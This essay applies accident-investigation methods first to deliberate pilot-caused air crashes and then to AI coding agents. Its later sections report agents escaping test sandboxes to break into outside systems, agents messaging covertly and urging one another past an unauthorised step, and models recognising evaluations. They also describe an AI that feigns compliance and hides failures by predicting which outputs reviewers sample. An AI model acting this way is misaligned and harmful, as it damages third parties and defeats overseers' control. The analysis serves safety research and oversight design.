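The captain had left the cockpit, and the relief first officer was alone at the controls. He said "I rely on God" several times. The autopilot disconnected, the throttles moved to idle, and about a second later the elevators moved to push the nose down. The captain returned and asked what was happening. Someone then cut off the fuel to both engines, and the two elevators moved in opposite directions. The NTSB interpreted the opposing elevator movements as the captain pulling on his control column while the first officer pushed on the other.

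The NTSB examined several failures of the elevator actuators, using simulations and a real 767 on the ground. None of the failures matched the recorded movements, and pilots in the simulator could recover from them. Egypt's aviation authority thought a fault in the right elevator was more likely, and pointed to sheared rivets in the recovered parts. It also argued that the first officer's words were an everyday religious phrase. The point about the words is fair, but a mechanical fault does not easily explain why the throttles moved before the nose went down, when there was no dive yet to respond to.

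In its 2002 report, the NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's flight control inputs but said the reason for his actions "was not determined." The report did not call the crash a suicide. It made no safety recommendations, although the NTSB had asked for cockpit image recorders in April 2000.

Indonesia led the investigation of SilkAir flight 185, and the NTSB commented on it. The Boeing 737 dived from 35,000 feet into a river in Sumatra on 19 December 1997, killing all 104 people on board. The voice recorder had stopped about six minutes before the data recorder, which stopped shortly before the dive. In the wreckage, the mechanism that tilts the stabiliser was at its nose-down limit.

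Investigators considered a jammed rudder valve, a fault that the NTSB blamed for two earlier 737 crashes. They also simulated the dive and found that sustained nose-down input from the pilots' controls could reproduce the radar track. Indonesia's committee nevertheless concluded in 2000 that the technical investigation had yielded no evidence to explain the cause. The NTSB wrote that no mechanical fault had contributed, that someone had probably disconnected the voice recorder on purpose, and that the accident "can be explained by intentional pilot action". It considered the captain more likely than the first officer to have made the nose-down inputs. The captain had lost money trading shares and his airline had disciplined him, but police in Singapore found no evidence of a motive.

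The two agencies had much the same evidence and seem to have disagreed mainly about how much proof a finding of intent requires. The NTSB's explanation fits more of the evidence because it accounts for both the dive and the voice recorder stopping. But the NTSB's phrase "can be explained by" is a weaker claim than "was caused by", and there is no recording of the last minutes. Indonesia's main recommendation was that manufacturers review the design of recorders so that they keep working until the end of a flight.

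In 2004 a jury in Los Angeles blamed the rudder valve and awarded $43.6 million to relatives of three of the victims. The jurors had not heard the NTSB's conclusions, because American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. That rule keeps lawyers from using the investigation as a tool, but it also allowed a court to reach a conclusion that neither set of investigators had supported.

### MH370

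Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. Its transponder stopped transmitting, and military radar showed the Boeing 777 turning back across Malaysia. For several more hours it exchanged automatic signals with a satellite, which suggest it flew south over the Indian Ocean. Pieces of the wing later washed up on islands and on the African coast, but searchers have not found the flight recorders.

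The Malaysian investigators tested Flight MH370's turn off its planned route in a simulator and concluded that someone had probably flown it manually. They looked into mechanical faults, a cargo of lithium batteries, and the possibility of someone taking control remotely, and found nothing to support these explanations. They found no worrying change in the pilots' behaviour, but could not exclude interference by a third party. In their 2018 report, they wrote that they were "unable to determine the real cause for the disappearance".

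This conclusion seems right, because a manual turn is consistent with a hijacker, a suicidal pilot, or a crew dealing with an emergency. The recommendations did not depend on knowing which of these was the cause. Many of them dealt with air traffic controllers, who were slow to raise the alarm, and with tracking aircraft over oceans. International standards now call for large airliners to report their position there at least every 15 minutes.

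The lack of a finding has been hard on the families. CNA's *Flight MH370 families want 'facts' as China court hears appeal* (2026) reports that relatives were still in court that July.

### China Eastern 5735

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 dived into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. The Civil Aviation Administration of China, which leads the investigation, has not published a final report. In its last annual update, in March 2024, it said that the crew were qualified, the weather was not dangerous and the radio communications were normal before the dive.

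The most informative document is a July 2022 recorder report from the NTSB, which helped to recover the data. The NTSB released the report after a Chinese citizen made a freedom of information request, and posted it on its website on 1 May 2026. *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735*, an article on the air accident site Fear of Landing, quotes the main passages and marks where they end.

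| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Both fuel switches moved from run to cutoff during cruise at 29,000 feet, and the engines then slowed | Stated in the NTSB report |
| The data recorder stopped at about 26,000 feet because the generators had stopped | Stated in the NTSB report |
| The control columns moved forward, and the control wheels swung from side to side | Visible in the report's graphs, but not discussed in its text |
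| Someone in the cockpit crashed the aircraft deliberately | Inferred by outside experts and the press |
| The pilots fought for control | Inferred from the movement of the wheels |
| Which pilot moved the switches | Not public |

Chen and Broderick add in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the NTSB's analysis found no technical fault that would explain the crash. But the report gives no probable cause.

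The press has gone further. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that aviation experts considered the dive a deliberate act, after what appeared to be a struggle. The San Mateo Daily Journal also wrote that the data suggested a struggle in the cockpit. A deliberate act is the most plausible explanation, because two separate switches moved in cruise and a sustained nose-down command followed. The struggle is less certain, because one frightened person trying to level the wings could also swing the wheel back and forth, and the graphs do not show who was holding it.

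The voice recorder might settle this. Unlike the data recorder, it has a battery, so it could keep recording after the engines stopped. Engineers recovered all four of its channels in excellent quality, but the NTSB gave the audio to the CAAC and kept no copy. When a citizen asked for a progress report in 2025, the CAAC reportedly refused, citing national security and social stability. Annex 13 allows investigators to keep cockpit recordings private, but it requires a public statement on each anniversary until the final report appears.

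### Air India 171

Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed about half a minute after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. In a preliminary report a month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) said that the two fuel switches had moved from run to cutoff about one second apart, just after takeoff, and moved back to run 10 to 14 seconds later. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not.

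The evidence of intent is weaker in the Air India crash, although the two crashes look alike, because someone moved the switches back and there was no dive command. A pilot has to lift each switch over a notch to move it, so an accidental knock is unlikely, but a pilot can still perform a familiar action at the wrong moment. The preliminary report also mentioned a 2018 American bulletin warning that the locking feature on some Boeing switches might be disengaged. Air India had not made the suggested inspections because they were not mandatory. *Air India crash probe nearing completion* (Roy) notes that the preliminary report did not establish what caused the switches to change position.

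In July 2026, several outlets reported progress on this question. Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) said that investigators had found no defect in the locking mechanism on the crashed aircraft, and IANS's *Air India Crash* (2026) said much the same. However, the New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) linked Boeing's test to a different flight, on which an Air India pilot had reported a faulty switch in February 2026. If this is correct, Boeing's result is weak evidence about the aircraft that crashed.

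The Federation of Indian Pilots disputes the focus on the crew. It ran its own simulator tests and thinks an electrical or other system failure is more likely, according to Chitra in *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash*. The federation is a party to the dispute, as is the captain's father, who has asked India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry. The federation's theory is still worth testing, because a flight recorder logs an electrical signal from each switch, not the pilot's hand movements. Analysts should treat the recorder as another feedback channel and ask what else could have produced the signal.

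The AAIB has asked the public not to speculate (*Ahmedabad Plane Crash*, IANS, 2026). It has also refused to share the cockpit recordings with an outside committee, citing an "absolute statutory prohibition" (*Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed*, The Pioneer, 2026). The AAIB expected a draft report in October. In November the government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was almost finished and asked for two or three more weeks. The final report was still unpublished at that point, and any claim that a pilot caused the crash on purpose is an inference.

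### Germanwings 9525

The evidence is much clearer for Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 that crashed in the French Alps on 24 March 2015, killing all 150 people on board. The captain left the cockpit during the cruise from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Within a minute, someone changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The co-pilot did not answer controllers, the cabin interphone or the captain's requests to come in. The voice recorder picked up the co-pilot's breathing and then heavy blows on the door.

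The French agency BEA also found that the co-pilot had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times on the outbound flight that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit. This makes a mistake or sudden illness very hard to believe. His normal breathing and repeated adjustments to the aircraft's speed during the descent also suggest that he was conscious.

The prosecutor in Marseille announced two days after the crash that the co-pilot appeared to have acted deliberately. Pilots' associations objected to the early release of details from the voice recorder. The prosecutor was right, and families had an interest in knowing, but by moving that quickly he could have accused an innocent man. BEA took almost a year to publish its report, and its investigation produced most of the findings that are useful for prevention.

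BEA's 2016 report attributes the crash to "the deliberate and planned action of the co-pilot", who was alone in the cockpit and had decided to kill himself. The report gives equal prominence to the medical system, which depended on pilots reporting their own illnesses. Its eleven recommendations cover topics such as medical confidentiality, insurance for pilots who lose their licence, and support from other pilots.

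### The door and the two-person rule

The captain could not get back into the cockpit because, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators had required doors that could resist intruders. An emergency code could open the A320's door if the pilots were unconscious, but someone inside could block the code. Designers wanted that option because a hijacker might force a member of the cabin crew to reveal the code.

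The trade-off depends on which side of the door the dangerous person is:

| | Cabin crew can always open the door | Pilots can block the door |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker in the cabin | May force someone to open it | Stays out |
| Attacker at the controls | The other pilot can return | The other pilot stays out |

The door's designers protected against hijackers outside the cockpit and assumed that anyone already inside was trustworthy. The assumption had some basis. On JetBlue flight 191 in 2012, the captain had a mental breakdown, and the first officer got him out of the cockpit and locked the door. BEA did not recommend changing the doors, because a way in for a locked-out pilot could also let in a hijacker.

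There had been a warning in November 2013, when a LAM Mozambique Airlines jet crashed in Namibia, killing all 33 people on board. Investigators found that the captain had apparently waited for the co-pilot to leave the cockpit, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend. The preliminary findings were public more than a year before the Germanwings crash. A safety team that had treated the door as a new function would have listed "a qualified pilot cannot enter" as a hazard, and the Namibia crash should have prompted them to review it.

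Instead of changing the door, regulators changed who stands behind it:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Before 2015 | American airlines already send a crew member into the cockpit when one pilot leaves, but many European airlines do not |
| 27 March 2015 | EASA recommends that at least two people be in the cockpit at all times |
| July 2016 | EASA lets airlines decide for themselves after assessing the risks |
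| April 2017 | Lufthansa and other German airlines announce that they will drop the rule |
| February 2021 | EU rules requiring psychological assessments and peer support for pilots take effect |

The rule was easy to introduce, and a second person might notice a strange altitude setting or open the door. But a cabin attendant may not recognise a dangerous setting or be able to stop a determined pilot. The procedure can also keep the door open longer and make it easier to predict when it will open. The attendant is also another possible insider, like an extra guard at a nuclear plant, and airlines screen cabin crew less thoroughly than pilots.

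The argument is hard to settle because the risks involved are too small to measure. Airlines made about 300 million flights in the decade to 2015, and two of these ended with a pilot locking out a colleague and crashing the plane. If the rule prevented half of such crashes, it would save roughly one flight in 300 million. An equal added risk from the attendant or the open door would cancel that benefit. The rule also works only if crews follow it, and at LAM, company procedure already forbade leaving the captain alone.

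EASA's decision to have each airline assess the risk therefore seems reasonable, provided the airline has other ways to find pilots who are unwell. The timing is less reassuring, because the relaxation came in 2016 but the binding rules on psychological assessment and peer support took effect only in 2021.

### What CAST adds when the act was deliberate

An investigator who thinks in chains of events could stop at the co-pilot. CAST, the method that researchers also applied to Stuxnet, instead asks why each controller failed to prevent the loss. For Germanwings, BEA's findings would fill in much of the analysis:

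| Controller | What it could have done | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Co-pilot | Reported his illness and stopped flying | Probably feared losing his licence and income |
| His own doctors | Warned the aviation authority or the airline | German rules did not make clear when danger to the public outweighs confidentiality |
| Aviation medical examiner | Withdrawn his medical certificate | Last examined him in July 2014, months before he became ill again |
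| Airline | Taken him off the schedule | Did not know that doctors had declared him unfit to work |
| Captain | Taken over the aircraft | Could not open the door |

Nearly all the medical feedback went through the co-pilot, who had reasons to withhold it. A regulator that depends on a carmaker's own laboratory tests has the same weakness. Stricter medical examinations would not necessarily fix the problem and might even encourage pilots to hide more. Insurance against losing a licence and confidential support from colleagues both reduce what a pilot loses by being honest.

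CAST needs some adjustment when an accident may have been deliberate. Analysts normally ask why an action made sense to the person at the time, and expect to find a wrong process model, as they would for the crews in the 737 MAX accidents. But the Germanwings co-pilot knew exactly what the aircraft was doing. His goal explains why he commanded the descent, so the analyst has to ask what he knew about the safety controls around him. He knew that the captain would leave the cockpit at some point, that the locked door would keep him out, and that nobody had passed on the co-pilot's diagnosis. A regulator or airline could change each of these conditions.

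BEA found most of this without using CAST, so the method was not essential. CAST might have added a row for the regulators. An analyst modeling the control structure would ask who compared the door's security benefit with its safety risks, and why the LAM crash did not change anyone's mind in time.

Critics of this approach worry that it dilutes responsibility. If a report lists five controllers that failed, a man who killed 149 other people can look like one of several contributing factors. The victims' relatives may reasonably find this offensive. Managers may also welcome an analysis in which everyone is partly at fault, because it puts less pressure on any one of them to resign.

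Defenders of CAST reply that explaining how an act was possible does not excuse it. Blaming the dead co-pilot could not prevent another crash, but changes to medical confidentiality or insurance might. This reply is convincing about prevention, though the objection is stronger when people who could have acted are still alive and an organisation offers a CAST report in place of discipline or prosecution. The best protection against this is to keep the safety investigation separate from proceedings to assign blame, as Annex 13 requires. Separation does not guarantee that anyone will be held to account. In 2020 a court in Essen dismissed claims by relatives of Germanwings victims against Lufthansa, the airline's parent company, because it considered the state responsible for the medical supervision of pilots.

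## Analysing an AI system that may be misused or may pursue its own goals

The Germanwings co-pilot was a trusted part of the system he attacked. A coding agent, an AI model that writes software and runs commands, could be in a similar position inside an AI company. It sometimes works for hours with little supervision, and it may edit the programs that the company uses to train and monitor its models. People can also misuse or trick the agent, so an analyst has to consider their intentions as well as any the agent has.

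*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) applies three methods of analysis to such an agent. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so readers can check parts of the analysis against real events.

### Losses and control structure

Carlucci and colleagues describe a generic company, pieced together from published safety policies, risk reports and laws. They list six losses: proprietary information, the integrity of ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over the company's infrastructure and code. They concentrate on the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control. By loss of control they mean that people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or halt the agent's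 changes in time to prevent serious harm.

All six losses are losses to the company. Carlucci and colleagues treat society as a separate stakeholder and leave out its losses to keep the system boundary clear. This makes the analysis easier to manage, but the main victims in July were outsiders. An analyst should probably add a seventh loss, in which the agent enters or damages someone else's system.

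The control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer, and the agent itself, which controls the company's code. This is a simplified version, with an added box on the right for everything else the agent reads:

```
                      +---------------------+
                      | Safety and security |
                      | oversight           |
                      +---------------------+
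                         |             ^
                    stop, replace   monitoring
                       output        reports
                         v             |
+----------+  tasks,  +---------------------+        +------------------+
| Software |  stop    | Coding agent        |  text  | Files, websites, |
| engineer | -------> |                     | <----- | other agents     |
|          | <------- |                     |        |                  |
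+----------+  results +---------------------+        +------------------+
                         |             ^
                   code, commands  test results
                         v             |
                      +---------------------+
                      | Company codebase    |
                      +---------------------+
```

Carlucci and colleagues list eight hazards. For example, the agent may have more permissions than its task requires, work faster than the oversight team can detect a problem and step in, or influence the tools the company uses to evaluate it.

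### Three roles for the agent

One unsafe control action on their list is that the agent runs commands beyond the scope of its task. The loss scenario depends on which of three roles the agent has:

| Role of the agent | How the unsafe command arises | Defence that fails | Defence that may work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool of a malicious user | An engineer, or someone using an engineer's account, asks for it | Asking the engineer to approve the command | Approval by a second person |
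| Target of manipulation | Someone plants instructions in a file or website that the agent reads | Trusting the agent's commands because the engineer is honest | Blocking risky commands once the agent has read text from outside |
| Component with its own goals | The agent chooses it to get a result that nobody asked for | Relying on the agent's own account of its work | Checks that the agent cannot alter |

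The malicious user is in the engineer's box on the diagram, the manipulator is in the box on the right, and the goal is inside the agent. Narrow permissions help in all three cases, as one would expect from Leveson's argument about intent. The third column shows why the analyst still has to consider each role separately.

The first two roles can overlap. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had deceived the model about the purpose of the work. They were outside customers, but an employee could misuse an internal agent in the same way and would probably have access to more valuable systems.

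### Who can stop the agent, and how soon

The first of the three methods, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), is for systems that have been planned but mostly not built. The analyst takes a description of how people intend to run the system and checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI companies do not publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources.

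They found about 50 points where the description was incomplete or inconsistent. Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out: maintaining the policy on what the agent may access, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents to the regulator, and pausing or restricting the agent's use. The sources named an executive who could approve temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who could cut back its use. These are gaps in the public record, and the companies may have filled them internally.

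Carlucci and colleagues used STPA, the second method, and found that a stop command can come after the agent has already produced something harmful. The safety team may recognise the problem but have to wait for approval, or the warning may sit in a queue. The researchers used a language model to draft about 250 loss scenarios of this kind and group them into broader types, so the list may reflect what that model tends to generate.

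The July incident at OpenAI is a fairly direct test of these findings. The company was testing several models on hacking exercises inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Agents got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they were looking for answers to the exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this timeline:

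| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who later handle the incident do not learn how much this matters |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opens an incident and closes some of the openings; testing later resumes |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
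| 11–12 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and gain wide access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The stop command therefore came about eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the agents took roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or about five a minute. Carlucci and colleagues had worried about a 30-minute delay between the end of an agent's session and human review. At that rate, agents could take about 150 more actions during the delay.

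The main problem at OpenAI was missing feedback. The company had software that monitored its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The tests also lacked the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products. The company later found that these safeguards could make such break-ins over 100 times rarer. Testing without safeguards helps measure what the model can do, but monitoring does not interfere with that aim.

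OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, so at least one of the gaps in the public record seems to have reflected a real weakness. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It might be safer to pause first and investigate afterwards, as the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh did when they could not confirm their own program. False alarms would then disrupt some work, but a research test is much easier to interrupt than a refinery.

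### How safeguards drift

The third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), looks for losses that develop while everything works more or less as usual. The analyst lists the activities in a system, such as writing code, reviewing it and monitoring the agent, and notes how the output of each affects the others. Small variations in several activities can then combine into a serious problem, although no single activity has failed. Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns:

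| Pattern | What happens | What the company could track |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Permissions accumulate, staff remove alerts that rarely find anything, and review rules stay the same while the amount of code grows | Number and age of exceptions; code changes per reviewer |
| Model swap | A new model arrives overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old one | Whether engineers retested the monitors before the change |
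| Codebase saturation | The agent's code becomes the standard against which people and tools judge its later code | Share of the tests that the agent wrote |
| Anchored review | The reviewer reads the agent's explanation first and looks for confirmation of it | Faults found when reviewers do not see the explanation |

The first pattern is a slow common-cause failure, in which the same pressures to work faster and trust the agent more weaken every safeguard. One company's monitoring passes about thirty summaries a week to human reviewers. If the use of agents doubles and the number of summaries stays the same, the share of the work that people see halves, even though nobody has decided to reduce oversight.

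FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how people are supposed to work, so they cannot say whether the four patterns are happening anywhere. They also had to set aside FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little.

A more basic limit is that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid monitoring would violate this assumption. The four patterns can all occur without such an agent, but each would help one, because a component that waits for controls to weaken benefits from any drift. After a FRAM analysis, the analyst should therefore ask how a goal-directed agent could exploit each weakness.

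### Complying only when it suits

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which Steve Barrett and colleagues wrote in December 2025, goes further into the agent's goals. They consider a person who controls a process that contains an AI, and give four reasons why the AI may not carry out a command:

1. It understands the purpose of the system better than the controller, and recognises that the command would create a hazard.
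2. Its designers trained it for only some of the intended goals, so it ignores commands that serve the others.
3. It has the intended goals but ranks them differently.
4. It has other goals, and complies only when a command supports them or does not get in their way.

Their example is an intelligence agency that uses an AI to flag bomb threats in chat messages. In the third case, training has taught the AI to value privacy so highly that it does not flag messages that would identify someone. In the fourth, the AI reads misinformation, concludes that a certain group is harmless, and hides its failure to flag that group's messages.

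An AI of the fourth kind can have a perfect record for years if its goals happen to match its orders. Barrett and colleagues point out that the difference may appear only when the controller changes an order. An analyst can test for this by occasionally changing some harmless instructions and checking whether the AI's behaviour changes accordingly. The first case needs more care, because an agency that forced its AI to obey every command would increase the danger whenever the AI was right.

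In STPA terms, Barrett and colleagues classify the fourth case as a flaw in the human controller's process model. The controller is wrong about the AI's goals and so does not shut it down. This fits the method well, but the corresponding requirement that the controller know the AI's goals is much harder to meet than a requirement to know the level of petrol in a tank.

### Good behaviour under test

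Companies mostly learn about a model's behaviour by testing it. Barrett and colleagues include a scenario in which the AI recognises that it is being evaluated, behaves as its designers want, and pursues other aims once it is in use. Volkswagen's cars did the same, except that the AI would recognise the test without anyone programming it to.

In a related scenario, the AI can predict which of its outputs people will check. Suppose the agency's AI handles 10,000 conversations and deliberately ignores 40 threats. If it can predict which 200 conversations the reviewers will sample, it can ignore threats only in the others, and the reviewers will find none of the 40. If it can't, a random sample of 200 will still miss all 40 about 45% of the time, but a random sample of 1,000 will miss them all less than 2% of the time. The agency therefore needs to keep the sample secret and make it large enough.

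Models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this. The study measured only recognition, and a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in ordinary use.

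Models can also make the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the company told its models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the exercises, they did have access. In six of 141,006 runs, models entered the real systems of three organisations. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

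| Model | What its written reasoning concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The target was real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | This might be the real internet, but was probably a simulation | Continued |
| A newer internal research model | The target was real | Stopped |

The newest model stopped, which is encouraging, but Anthropic rightly warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases. The Mythos 5 run adds a loss scenario in which the agent does harm because it mistakes a real system for an exercise. More realistic exercises could make this mistake more likely. Engineers make exercises realistic partly so that models will not recognise them, but as Anthropic points out, realism is then no proof that a target is real. The safest remedy is for engineers to check the isolation themselves, so that protecting outsiders does not depend only on the model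 correctly identifying its environment.

### Several agents at once

Barrett and colleagues leave several cases out of their detailed analysis, including malicious people inside or outside the system, interactions between AI agents, AI controllers, and the managers and regulators above the human controller. This is reasonable because they present their work as a first study of the simplest loop, but the analysis doesn't cover the misuse described above or much of what happened at OpenAI.

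*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that around 1,200 agents were supposed to work alone in separate sandboxes, but found a way to leave each other messages and then divided up the work. In one exchange, an agent hesitated because an action looked unauthorised. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a deadline, and the first one continued. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the others.

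The agent that hesitated was a target of manipulation by another copy of the company's own software. STPA can represent this as a command from a controller that has no authority to give it. Carlucci and colleagues use a diagram with only one agent, which would not prompt anyone to look for such commands. Connecting every pair of 1,200 agents would take about 720,000 arrows, so it is more practical to add one box for any place where one agent can leave text that another will read, and then ask who monitors it.

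### Who investigates

In aviation, an official investigator holds the flight recorders. The AI companies hold the records of their own incidents, and they did most of the investigating in 2026:

| Investigator | What it could examine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with outside advisers | Its own records of the Hugging Face incident | It was investigating itself |
| Hugging Face | Traces of the intrusion on its own systems | It had only the victim's side |
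| Staff of METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups | Agents' behaviour and reasoning, during six days at OpenAI | OpenAI chose the period they could examine |
| Anthropic, with the firm that ran its exercises | 141,006 test runs | Both had contributed to the error |
| European Commission | The companies' answers to its questions | It had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December |

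METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside accident report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the team to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and the late detection, which a CAST analyst would most want to explain. Readers debating the investigation's limits in *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong discussion, noted that OpenAI allowed more access than it first planned, inviting the team back twice after a visit that was meant to last two days.

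METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before it knew whose agents were responsible, but the FBI's response is not public.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another incident, in which an unreleased OpenAI model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that in September the Commission said it was looking into a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website.

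The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies.

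It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these events, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during internal tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of that research properly, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to such failures. If it does not, a company could have a serious incident during testing and no regulator would be entitled to the evidence.

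### Does the agent have goals of its own?

Anthropic wrote that it saw no evidence of any model pursuing "a goal of its own". It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, because the models did what the exercise asked while mostly holding a false belief about their surroundings. OpenAI called its agents' behaviour misaligned and listed cheating and adopting other agents' goals among the causes. The accounts differ partly because OpenAI's agents broke through barriers, while Anthropic's used a connection that someone had left open.

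The companies may also mean different things by "goal". OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. A sceptic could say that the goal was therefore OpenAI's, and that OpenAI had specified it badly. Others would reply that an agent that seeks a high score by means its owner forbids has a different goal from its owner, wherever that goal came from. Barrett and colleagues take this second view, describing a controller who believes the AI is pursuing one objective when training has rewarded a slightly different one.

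An analyst can complete most of the analysis without settling this question. Unlike MCAS, a goal-directed component tends to look for another way to reach its goal when one is blocked. For example, OpenAI's agents lost their internet access in early July and had found another way to get online by 8 July.

The agents' behaviour also depended on their model of their controller, as in the extended control loop. Many already had the answer to their exercise but wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found it, so they continued attacking Hugging Face for days in search of a more convincing solution.

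For each loss scenario, the analyst needs to know which result the agent's behaviour tends towards, what information that behaviour depends on, and what the agent does when its first attempt fails. Engineers can investigate all three by repeating a task in a secure environment and changing one condition at a time.

The choice of remedy depends partly on whether the harm came from the system's goals or from a false belief. If a false belief caused it, accurate information may be enough. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented its incidents. This explanation is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued in all four runs after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic says the model assumed that real systems were part of the challenge, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

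If the agent would continue even with accurate information, the company has to block the action or change what the agent gains by it. At OpenAI, 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in their messages had never been solved by any of its models. The company now rewards models during training for reporting that a task is impossible and stopping. This reduces what an agent gains by cheating, provided that it cannot earn the same reward by giving up on tasks that are merely difficult.

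How long a goal lasts also matters. Limits on each task may be enough if the goal ends with the task, but a goal that persists could affect everything else the agent does, including any work on the tools that monitor the agent. The 2026 incidents do not show which is more likely, so for now it seems sensible for companies to keep their agents away from those tools.
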